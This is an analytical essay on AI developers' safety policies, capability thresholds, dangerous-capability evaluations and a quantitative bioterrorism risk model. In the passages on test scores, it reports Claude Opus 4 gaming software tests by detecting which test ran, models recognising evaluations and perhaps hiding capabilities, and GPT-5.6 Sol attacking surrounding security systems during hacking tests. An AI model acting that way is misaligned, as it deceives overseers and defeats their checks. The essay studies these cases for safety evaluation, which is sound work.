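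If the developer does not set a limit first, it can decide what counts as safe enough after seeing the results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but also decides what a good argument is, and that a company can always convince itself if enough depends on the answer. He sees the old safety levels as a way to constrain Anthropic, or at least to make it admit when it broke its word. He also complains that the new policy lacks a gate before release. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on each Risk Report, except where marginal risk plays a major role.

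In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic replies that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that rivals' conduct might lead it to do so. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company will not follow. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility.

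GovAI's point is a good reason not to make promises that nobody believes, but it does little to show that a published argument will restrain a company that badly wants to release a model. OpenAI's dissenting reports and vetoes would probably help more because they give a sceptic inside the company a formal role and some power, although the people with the vetoes still work for OpenAI.

Safety cases also cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's February rating for known weapons relied partly on filters that block dangerous conversations about biology. The company later discovered that an internal setting had switched off both the filters and their logs on platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the gap opened in May 2025, lasted 11 months, and affected about 50,000 contractors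 and 133 million exchanges. The February report described the filters without mentioning the gap, because nobody at Anthropic knew about it.

Anthropic had another model search all the exchanges. It flagged 1,197, most of which came from the company's own staff or from deliberate tests. Reviewers read the remaining 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse. Anthropic still concluded that undiscovered problems of this kind had become more likely, and changed its rating from "very low" to "low but not negligible". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the change as a downgrade of the February verdict.

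Thresholds have the same weakness, since a developer cannot set one for a danger it has not imagined. But in a safety case, the developer can state the assumption openly, as Anthropic does in August when it claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient". A reviewer can then look for missing threats. Mowshowitz identifies some possible omissions, noting that version 3 no longer covers cyberattacks or radiological and nuclear weapons. Such a case covers a model's safety "as a whole" only for the threats it lists.

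### What outside reviewers can add

Proponents of safety cases can answer much of the worry about self-deception by having outsiders check the argument. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage, which was reviewed by an internal stress-testing team and by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Both could read the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and, according to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, the company asked them whether the removals were appropriate. Anthropic largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and it published the report without waiting for consensus, so the reviewers could not block the decision.

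Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the conclusions. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. Anthropic may already have made its decision by then, though it hopes to move the review earlier. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

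Anthropic asked one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to review the August chapter on misalignment. Clubic reports that the model had access to internal messages and code, and finished in 24 minutes. It judged the chapter honest overall but called one passage more reassuring than the facts supported. The criticism may well be useful, but the favourable verdict is weak evidence that the chapter is honest, because the chapter is about whether such models can be trusted.

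According to thezvi's summary, METR has also questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting while affirming that the risk is low. A reviewer can reasonably reject part of an argument and accept its conclusion on other grounds. But without a shared definition of "low", METR and Anthropic could both use the word and mean very different probabilities.

Anthropic says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case and whether each case is adequate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body could begin by publishing the probability ranges for "low" and "very low", so that reviewers of different companies' cases would apply the same scale.

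## Whether tests can show that a threshold has been crossed

Developers who set capability limits need tests that show when a model has reached one. They have seldom claimed that their tests prove a model has done so. More often, they have said they could not rule it out and have added safeguards as a precaution.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making weapons of mass destruction | Cannot rule it out, so adds safeguards |
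| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical, High | Has no definitive evidence, but treats the model as High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity, High | Cannot rule it out, so treats the model as High |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1, known chemical or biological weapons | Treats the model as having reached it |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-2, novel chemical or biological weapons | Judges that the model has not reached it |
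| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity, Critical | Cannot rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity, Critical | Concludes that the model has reached it |

### Indirect evidence in biology

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include stronger filters against misuse and stronger security against theft. Most of the company's tests were rule-out tests, in which a low score indicates that the model falls short of the threshold for those safeguards. In a rule-in test, a high score indicates that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic finds rule-in tests much harder to run because they typically require a trial with human users.

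Anthropic ran one trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times by Anthropic's calculation. Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and thought that five times or more would create significant additional risk. The uplift from Opus 4 was below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the danger.

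That caution was justified, because groups this small give imprecise results. Anthropic reports a margin of ±13 percentage points for both averages. A score of 63% with Opus 4 would be an uplift of more than five times if the control group's true score was 12%, but only about 1.7 times if it was 38%.

The upper limit was also flawed, because no model could have reached a fivefold uplift. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative condition was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. A model could have met it if "raw uplift" refers to the score itself, but not if it refers to the difference between the groups, which could have been at most 0.75.

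Other tests gave conflicting results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score below 0.5 as ruling out the danger and a score above 0.8 as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the threshold of 27, and every participant in the planning trial made critical errors. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.5 and 0.8 on both virology tasks, yet Anthropic concluded from the evidence as a whole that it didn't need the ASL-3 safeguards.

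Anthropic's policy at the time required the safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic said it might remove them from Opus 4 if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, asked exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether such tests measure the risk from amateurs at all. Other developers had less evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial with human participants only for Anthropic.

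When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, OpenAI relied on question sets and expert opinion to assess it. The system beat a strong PhD-level expert on one set of laboratory troubleshooting questions but did worse than the median expert on another. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. It answered four, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could considerably help people who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills, and some of the system's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

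OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It was cautious because earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and a series of improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model over the threshold. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a gradual change. But ailabwatch found in *ChatGPT Agent* that the system performed much like o3, which OpenAI had not rated High. The High rating may therefore reflect a change in how OpenAI weighed the evidence as much as a change in ability.

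Boaz Barak of OpenAI said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards, even though the company couldn't be sure they were needed (Fortune, 2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *Risky Business* praises the decision as an example for other developers.

A year later, in June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Until a few weeks earlier, a model had only to assist expert-backed teams to cross CB-2. Under that wording, Anthropic would have found it harder to argue that Mythos 5 fell short.

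Anthropic has since treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and deployed it with the same protections as Claude Opus 5. It also judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was below CB-2. In an outside review, MCNAIR points out that this second judgement depends on tests that need a lot of human labour. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

### Direct evidence in cybersecurity

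OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced, useful exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to increase the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes one test for each skill. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, was the first to pass all three. OpenAI considers passing them "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, partly because its simulated networks have no active defenders and are tidier than real ones. It still rated the model High because it could no longer rule out that the model had the abilities that define that rating.

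OpenAI had kept the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. On the test that OpenAI associates with consistency, the old model scored 87% and the new one 90%. OpenAI used 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. On that test alone, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The security company Irregular independently tested GPT-5.3-Codex and found it "materially similar" to its predecessors. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model scored 86% on individual network-security tasks but completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular reasonably describes the High rating as a "conservative deployment posture". In March, OpenAI extended the High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

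The evidence about Astra was much stronger. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that, based on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts, the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI continued testing but paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

Astra then scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and, separately, gained full control of a well-protected operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached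 the Critical threshold.

In these tests Astra did much of what the threshold describes. Testers can let a model attack their own computers and see whether the attack works. In biology they have to infer the danger from quizzes, written plans and harmless laboratory work, because they cannot let a model help someone build a biological weapon. Even with direct tests of Astra, someone had to decide whether success against a browser and an operating system was enough to meet a threshold that refers to "many" well-protected critical systems.

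### Why scores leave room for judgement

A test can make a model look less capable than it is if testers fail to draw out its best performance, a problem called under-elicitation. SecureBio encountered this in two tests of ChatGPT agent, which began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches, and scored below o3. Refusals have a similar effect. GPT-5.2 Thinking appeared to do worse on one set of biology questions because it refused or avoided 30% of them. OpenAI counts such refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

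Testers often use versions of a model without safeguards to avoid this problem, but these versions may not show its full ability either. On one of Anthropic's virology tasks, the finished models did better than the versions without safeguards. OpenAI therefore describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Scores also depend on how testers count repeated attempts. In some of its cyber tests, OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. Under this rule, a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would get credit for about 72% of the challenges (1 − 0.9¹²). The rule suits cyberattacks because an attacker can usually tell which attempt worked. Anthropic prefers the average score for its questions on creative biology because an attacker would not know which answers were correct. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on these questions,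 but its best answers out of 30 attempts averaged 0.81.

Other faults in tests make a model look more capable than it is. If the model can find the answers online or remembers them from training, a high score is weak evidence that it can solve new problems. Anthropic found signs of this in tests of pathogen analysis, where models could do very well by searching the literature.

As models improve, they can saturate a test, which means they score so well that it can no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. Experts average 22.1% on a virology test that several developers use, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of Sonnet 4, had already exceeded that. Anthropic also used a programming task to rule out a certain level of independent work, with a limit of 20% successful attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in about 33% of attempts and Sonnet 4 in about 28%, so Anthropic stopped using the task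 for that purpose. Once models exceed the limit on such a test, the tester has to find a harder one or rely more on opinion. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 but thought the process behind such decisions was "breaking down".

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in tests, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. When asked to make a piece of software pass its tests, Claude Opus 4 wrote code that checked which test was running and returned the expected error. A model that recognises a test for dangerous capabilities could likewise hide what it can do.

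The same doubt affects tests of behaviour. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be much less prone to such attacks, or it may have recognised that it was being tested.

Even a perfect measurement would not settle what "significantly uplift" means. Deloitte's specialists had no fixed limit when they examined Opus 4. They reported on whether releasing it without ASL-3 safeguards would "meaningfully increase" the risk.

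### A randomised laboratory trial

Written plans and quizzes do not test the practical skills that biologists learn in the laboratory, and experts disagree about how much those skills matter. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that tested them directly. They assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models from mid-2025, and had both groups carry out harmless laboratory tasks related to work with viruses.

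In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group. If the groups were nearly equal in size, that is four people and five people. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models moderately reducing the chance of success, having no effect on it, or more than doubling it.

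The trial is good evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. If they could, far more than four people would have finished. It also shows why a high score on a biology quiz is weak evidence that a novice could do the work. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. A standard calculation suggests that an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

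The estimate of 1.4 times also applies to a single task, and small advantages can compound over several. If an attacker had to complete three tasks and gained the same advantage on each, the overall uplift would be about 2.7 times (1.4³), and the interval would run from about 0.4 to 18. The sequence results show no such gain, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

The trial cannot show how much newer models help. They may explain procedures better or spot more of a novice's mistakes, or practical skill may remain the main obstacle however good the advice is. A new trial could show which is true, but a large one takes months, and developers may have released more capable models by the time the results appear. Anyone deciding about a new model will probably have to do so without a trial of it.

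### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision should depend on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

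Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) to choices that researchers make before they reach a conclusion. In studies of the chemical dioxin, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours makes a false alarm more likely and a missed danger less likely. AI testers face similar choices when they grade a plan, count a refusal or decide how many attempts to allow a model.

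A simple rule makes the role of these costs explicit. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C₁ the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be needless, and C₂ the cost of missing a real danger. If the developer adds safeguards, it makes a mistake only when the model is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C₁. If it does not, it makes a mistake only when the model is dangerous, and the expected cost is p × C₂. It should therefore add safeguards when

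p × C₂ > (1 − p) × C₁.

Rearranging this gives

p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂).

If needless safeguards cost 1 and a missed danger costs 99, the developer should act as soon as the probability of danger exceeds 1%.

| Cost of needless safeguards | Cost of a missed danger | Add safeguards if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |

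The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues can therefore lead two developers to opposite decisions. Suppose both consider a model dangerous if it more than doubles a novice's chance of success on a typical task. If the uncertainty in the trial's estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the mid-2025 models were dangerous in this sense. A developer should add safeguards if it considers leaving a dangerous model without them nine times as bad as adding them unnecessarily, but not if it considers the two mistakes equally bad.

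The rule assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm. If they prevented only half of it, the limit in the 1-and-99 case would rise from 1% to about 2%. Needless safeguards also do harm beyond the money the developer spends on them. OpenAI expects Astra's safety checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and may leave society vulnerable if they wait for conclusive data.

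The public bears most of C₂, so a company has a reason to set it too low. If a missed danger would cause a loss of 99 to society but only 9 to the company, a company that counted only its own losses would wait until the probability of danger passed 10% instead of 1%.

In 1956, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, since they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. This would be useful in AI, where testers could publish their estimate of p and someone else could decide how bad each kind of error would be. Testers would still have to make judgements, because Douglas's point about doubtful cases also applies to the evidence behind the estimate.

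### "Shown to have crossed" and "cannot rule out"

A developer that adds safeguards only when tests have shown that a model crossed a threshold requires a high probability of danger before acting. If "shown" means 95% certain, the developer is treating needless safeguards as 19 times as bad as a missed danger. Hardly anyone would accept that weighting for a biological attack that could kill thousands. A developer that adds safeguards whenever it "cannot rule out" the danger reverses the burden of proof. If it considers a danger ruled out once the probability falls below 1%, it is treating a missed danger as 99 times as bad as needless safeguards. That weighting is much easier to defend, and it supports the precautionary decisions about Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent even if both models later turned out to be harmless.

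The main objection to the second standard is that every strong model may meet it. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" applies to any model, because no test can reduce the probability of danger to zero. Saturated tests create the same problem even when the developer has set a limit on that probability, such as 1%.

Suppose that, before testing, a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. On a good rule-out test, 95% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones get a high score. A low score then reduces the probability of danger to about 0.7%, which is enough to clear the model. Suppose that a few years later, 99% of dangerous models and 98% of harmless ones get a high score. A high score now leaves the probability of danger at about 10%, so the developer learns almost nothing from it and has to add safeguards to nearly every model it tests.

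Something like this may be happening in biology. When OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in August 2025, it repeated that it had no definitive evidence, and by February 2026 it was routinely treating its recent models as High. Protecting all of them may still be right if missing a danger would be bad enough, but the rating then no longer helps anyone tell which models need the most protection.

The standard still distinguishes between models, though. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 in the same round of tests that left it unable to clear Opus 4, and OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High in cybersecurity. Developers can keep the standard useful by replacing saturated tests and by stating how improbable a danger must be before they consider it ruled out. The safety margins in the EU's code of practice also allow for uncertainty. A developer can also take temporary precautions, as OpenAI did when it restricted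 its work on Astra while it could not rule out Critical capability. It had much better evidence 25 days later.

Anthropic seems to have applied a less cautious standard to CB-2. In 2025 it had to add safeguards unless it could show that a model was well below the threshold. But in June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, while admitting that this was much less clear than before. A novel weapon could do more damage than a known one, which is a reason to require stronger evidence of safety. Safeguards against it might also be a greater burden, for example if Anthropic had to withhold the model from legitimate researchers. If the damage and the burden were both ten times as great as for CB-1, the rule would give the same limit on probability for both thresholds. Anthropic could defend a less cautious standard for CB-2 only if the burden of safeguards had grown by a larger factor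 than the damage from a missed danger.

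## Turning a test result into expected deaths: a bioterrorism model

Even if a test proves that an AI system has crossed a threshold, its developer still doesn't know how many deaths to expect. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates this number for one kind of attack, in which up to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation make a virus and start an epidemic. Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

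Righetti leaves out states, larger groups and agents that do not spread from person to person, so his figures cover only part of the biological risk from AI. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to improve their chances.

### Six parameters

Righetti multiplies six quantities:

people × share able to make a virus × share not stopped × yearly rate of attempts × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic = expected deaths a year.

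He estimates the first four separately for biologists with a doctorate in laboratory work, for graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and for everyone else. These are his central values for a world without the new AI capabilities.

| Parameter | Biologists | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
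| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those whom nothing else would stop | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The number of people has the best evidence behind it. American universities award about 435,000 STEM bachelor's degrees a year. Righetti multiplies this by 25 to include people who graduated in earlier years, by 0.6 to exclude those without enough money, and by 3.5 to extend the count to the rest of the world. The result is about 23 million, which he lowered to 20 million after checking it against private sources.

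Experts disagree much more about laboratory success. Some whom Righetti interviewed thought even a trained biologist would struggle with a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could manage. In an earlier study, 12 experts put the chance of success at 0 to 5% for novices and 55 to 75% for highly skilled people. After Righetti adjusted for how soon most people would give up, a larger survey implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for biologists. He estimates 1% for the graduates, with a range of 0.1% to 4%.

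To estimate the chance of overcoming obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police, Righetti looked at how often other difficult crimes succeed. Individuals obtained a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in 21 of 82 recorded attempts, two of 32 plots against US presidents injured the target, and 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. These success rates range from 6% to 78%, so they do little to narrow the estimate.

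Righetti's results tables label this parameter as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", which is the wrong way round. In the body of the report he calls the same figures success rates, and he gives biologists the higher one because he thinks they are better at overcoming obstacles. He also uses them as success rates in his calculation, where 33,000 biologists who could make a virus become 22,000 after this step. If the label were right, only about 11,000 would remain. The value for STEM graduates also differs between the detailed tables (26%), the summary (33%) and the text (50%).

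The yearly rate of attempts is the hardest parameter to estimate, because very few people want to start an epidemic. A search of past cases found about two STEM graduates in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they had been able to make one. Righetti converts this to 0.01 attempts a year per million graduates. Plots to kill US presidents, his second comparison, are about ten times as frequent. His estimate of 0.03 lies between the two. He gives less weight to a survey in which some answers seem unreasonably high to him.

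Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying three judged probabilities: 40% that a suitable virus is already known, 50% that the attacker picks it, and 80% that it then spreads. This gives 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He withholds most of his reasoning because it could help an attacker, which is sensible but means the public cannot check the estimate.

Righetti estimates the last parameter from records of natural epidemics. Most of the sources he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to 0.4 million to 1.1 million, so the result depends heavily on extremely rare events.

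### The trigger

Righetti then asks what would change if AI systems passed two tests. One is a randomised trial with 100 STEM graduates, who have three months and $100,000 to produce a virus about as complex as influenza. The control group can use the internet and AI models of 2023, and the other group can use versions of the best current models that do not refuse dangerous questions. The AI passes if it raises the share who succeed by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%.

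In the other test, STEM graduates spend two weeks writing attack plans with the help of AI, and a panel appointed by the US national security community grades them. The AI passes if the plans score seven out of nine on average, which is "satisfactory" in the grading scheme. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

This trigger is far more precise than "meaningful help to novices". Two reviewers who saw the same trial results would almost certainly agree on whether the AI had reached it. The mid-2025 models in the trial by Hong and colleagues fell far short of a 10-point gain, although that trial used different tasks.

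### The results

Righetti gives each parameter a range as well as a central value. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from each range, multiplies the values together and repeats this 100,000 times. The brackets in the table show the range containing 90% of the results. Eleven reviewers also made estimates, and the table gives the medians of those estimates.

| Estimate | Without the new AI | With AI that passes both tests |
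|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack (Righetti) | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic (Righetti) | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic (reviewers) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year (Righetti) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
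| Expected deaths a year (reviewers) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

All these figures assume that developers add no new safeguards. Righetti estimates that expected deaths would rise to about 52,000 a year if AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus.

The published results come from simulation, so multiplying the central values does not reproduce them exactly. Without the new AI, multiplying gives a yearly probability of 0.16%, close to the published 0.15%. But multiplying 0.16% by 2.5 million deaths gives 4,000 expected deaths a year, twice the published 2,000.

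The gap arises because Righetti's 2,000 is the median of the simulated results, whereas "expected deaths" normally refers to the mean. A few simulated epidemics are so deadly that they raise the mean far above the median. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the published ranges imply a mean about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without the new AI and more than 50,000 with it. A developer whose criterion is a limit on expected deaths should compare that limit with the mean, because using the median could lead it to approve a model wrongly.

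### Which assumptions drive the answer

Righetti's yearly probability rises about sevenfold, but the trial would directly measure only one of the changes behind the increase. The table starts from his central values and adds his changes one at a time.

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No new AI | 0.16% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
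| Biologists' success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Other people's success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| STEM graduates and other people become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The result for STEM graduates accounts for about a third of the total increase. Righetti assumes that AI that can help them would also help biologists and people without a science degree, and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. These assumptions are plausible, but the trial would test neither.

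Greater willingness matters so much because AI has already multiplied the number of people who could succeed. Without that increase, doubling the rate of attempts in the same two groups would raise the yearly probability only from 0.16% to 0.20%. Righetti's simulations show the same interaction. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year when he raises only STEM graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raises only their rate of attempts to one per million. They exceed 100,000 when he makes both changes.

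The second test, on attack plans, changes none of the numbers. Righetti keeps 26% as the share of people whom nothing else would stop, because he expects two effects to cancel out. AI would help with planning, but the additional people who got through the laboratory stage would be less capable on average than those who can today. He may be right, but a developer could not use the calculation to work out how much a better or worse score for the plans should matter.

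Righetti also assumes that the 10-point gain in the trial would be the same in the real world. The trial's participants would have a laboratory, a budget and a financial reward for success. He estimates that of the people who put in a month of effort, only about a third would continue for three months and about 8% for a year. If most would-be attackers gave up before they had learned enough from AI, the real gain could be well below 10 points. It could also be higher among the few who kept going for longer than the trial.

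The new AI also changes who poses most of the threat. Without it, biologists, by far the smallest group, account for about three-quarters of the probability, but with it, STEM graduates account for about 60%. Safeguards that mainly stop novices would therefore do little to reduce today's risk but could prevent much of the increase from the new AI.

### Checking where a threshold belongs

Righetti compares the additional 12,000 deaths a year with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He values each life at about $8.75 million, a figure the US government uses, so the deaths amount to roughly $100 billion. He concludes that an AI system passing both tests meets OpenAI's definition, and that crossing this threshold would probably call for targeted safeguards. The attack also moves into a more worrying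 category on the risk matrix in Britain's National Risk Register.

The comparison works for deaths but not for economic losses. Righetti summarizes OpenAI's economic figure as $100 billion, but OpenAI wrote "hundreds of billions". His estimate of the losses would also be larger if he included economic damage beyond the value of the lives.

A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI's definition sets no limit on probability. Every epidemic in the calculation kills more than 10,000 people, so each counts as severe, even if AI played no part in it. Righetti compares the definition with expected deaths, which in effect turns it into a limit on the expected deaths an AI system may add each year. OpenAI has not adopted such a limit, and a system that added a few hundred expected deaths a year would fall within it.

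The calculation is more useful in reverse, to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Suppose a developer decides that AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic, and counts only the direct help to STEM graduates. With Righetti's central values, each percentage-point increase in the share of graduates who succeed adds about 0.03 percentage points to that probability. The developer should therefore act when the gain in the trial reaches about three percentage points, well below Righetti's ten.

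That answer depends heavily on how many graduates would try. The table uses the lowest, central and highest values in Righetti's range.

| Attempts a year per million STEM graduates | Gain in the trial at which AI adds 0.1 points of risk |
|---|---|
| 0.003 | 32 percentage points |
| 0.03 | 3.2 percentage points |
| 0.3 | 0.3 percentage points |

With the lowest estimate of the rate of attempts, the developer could release an AI system that enabled almost a third of STEM graduates to make a virus. With the highest, it would have to act on a gain too small for any realistic trial to detect. Testing the AI can't show which estimate is right, because the rate of attempts depends on people's intentions.

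Righetti's trial would be too small to reliably detect even the gain that he uses as his trigger. If the true success rates were 1% and 11%, the difference between two groups of 50 people would be statistically significant by the usual standard only about one time in three. He assumes that another team would replicate the result, which would help to prevent false alarms but not to detect gains that the first trial missed.

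### What other forecasters expected

Six of the 11 reviewers were experts in biology, terrorism or related fields, and five were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The reviewers' medians were close to Righetti's, which he takes as support for his estimates. But they had read a draft containing his reasoning and numbers, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. For some parameters, two reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap.

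The experts also expected a much smaller effect from AI than Righetti did. Their median for expected deaths rose by 2,000 a year, from 5,000 to 7,000, while his estimate rose by 12,000. They thought about 350,000 people would become able to carry out an attack, whereas he thought 981,000 would. For a developer deciding whether to add safeguards, this sixfold disagreement about the increase in deaths matters more than the rough agreement about the level.

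A larger group made forecasts without seeing Righetti's figures. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, asked them to estimate the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

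These figures have the same order of magnitude as Righetti's. The survey's question includes laboratory accidents, which raises the estimate, but requires ten times as many deaths, which lowers it. The survey is only partly independent confirmation, because Righetti helped to write it and used its answers for several of his parameters.

According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a forum summary of the study, the experts' estimates fell back close to the original 0.3% when they assumed both mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and safeguards on the AI models. If they are right, a developer could prevent most of the added risk without withholding its model, but only if governments also introduced the screening. The experts estimated the effect of both measures together, so we can't tell how much the developer's own safeguards would achieve.

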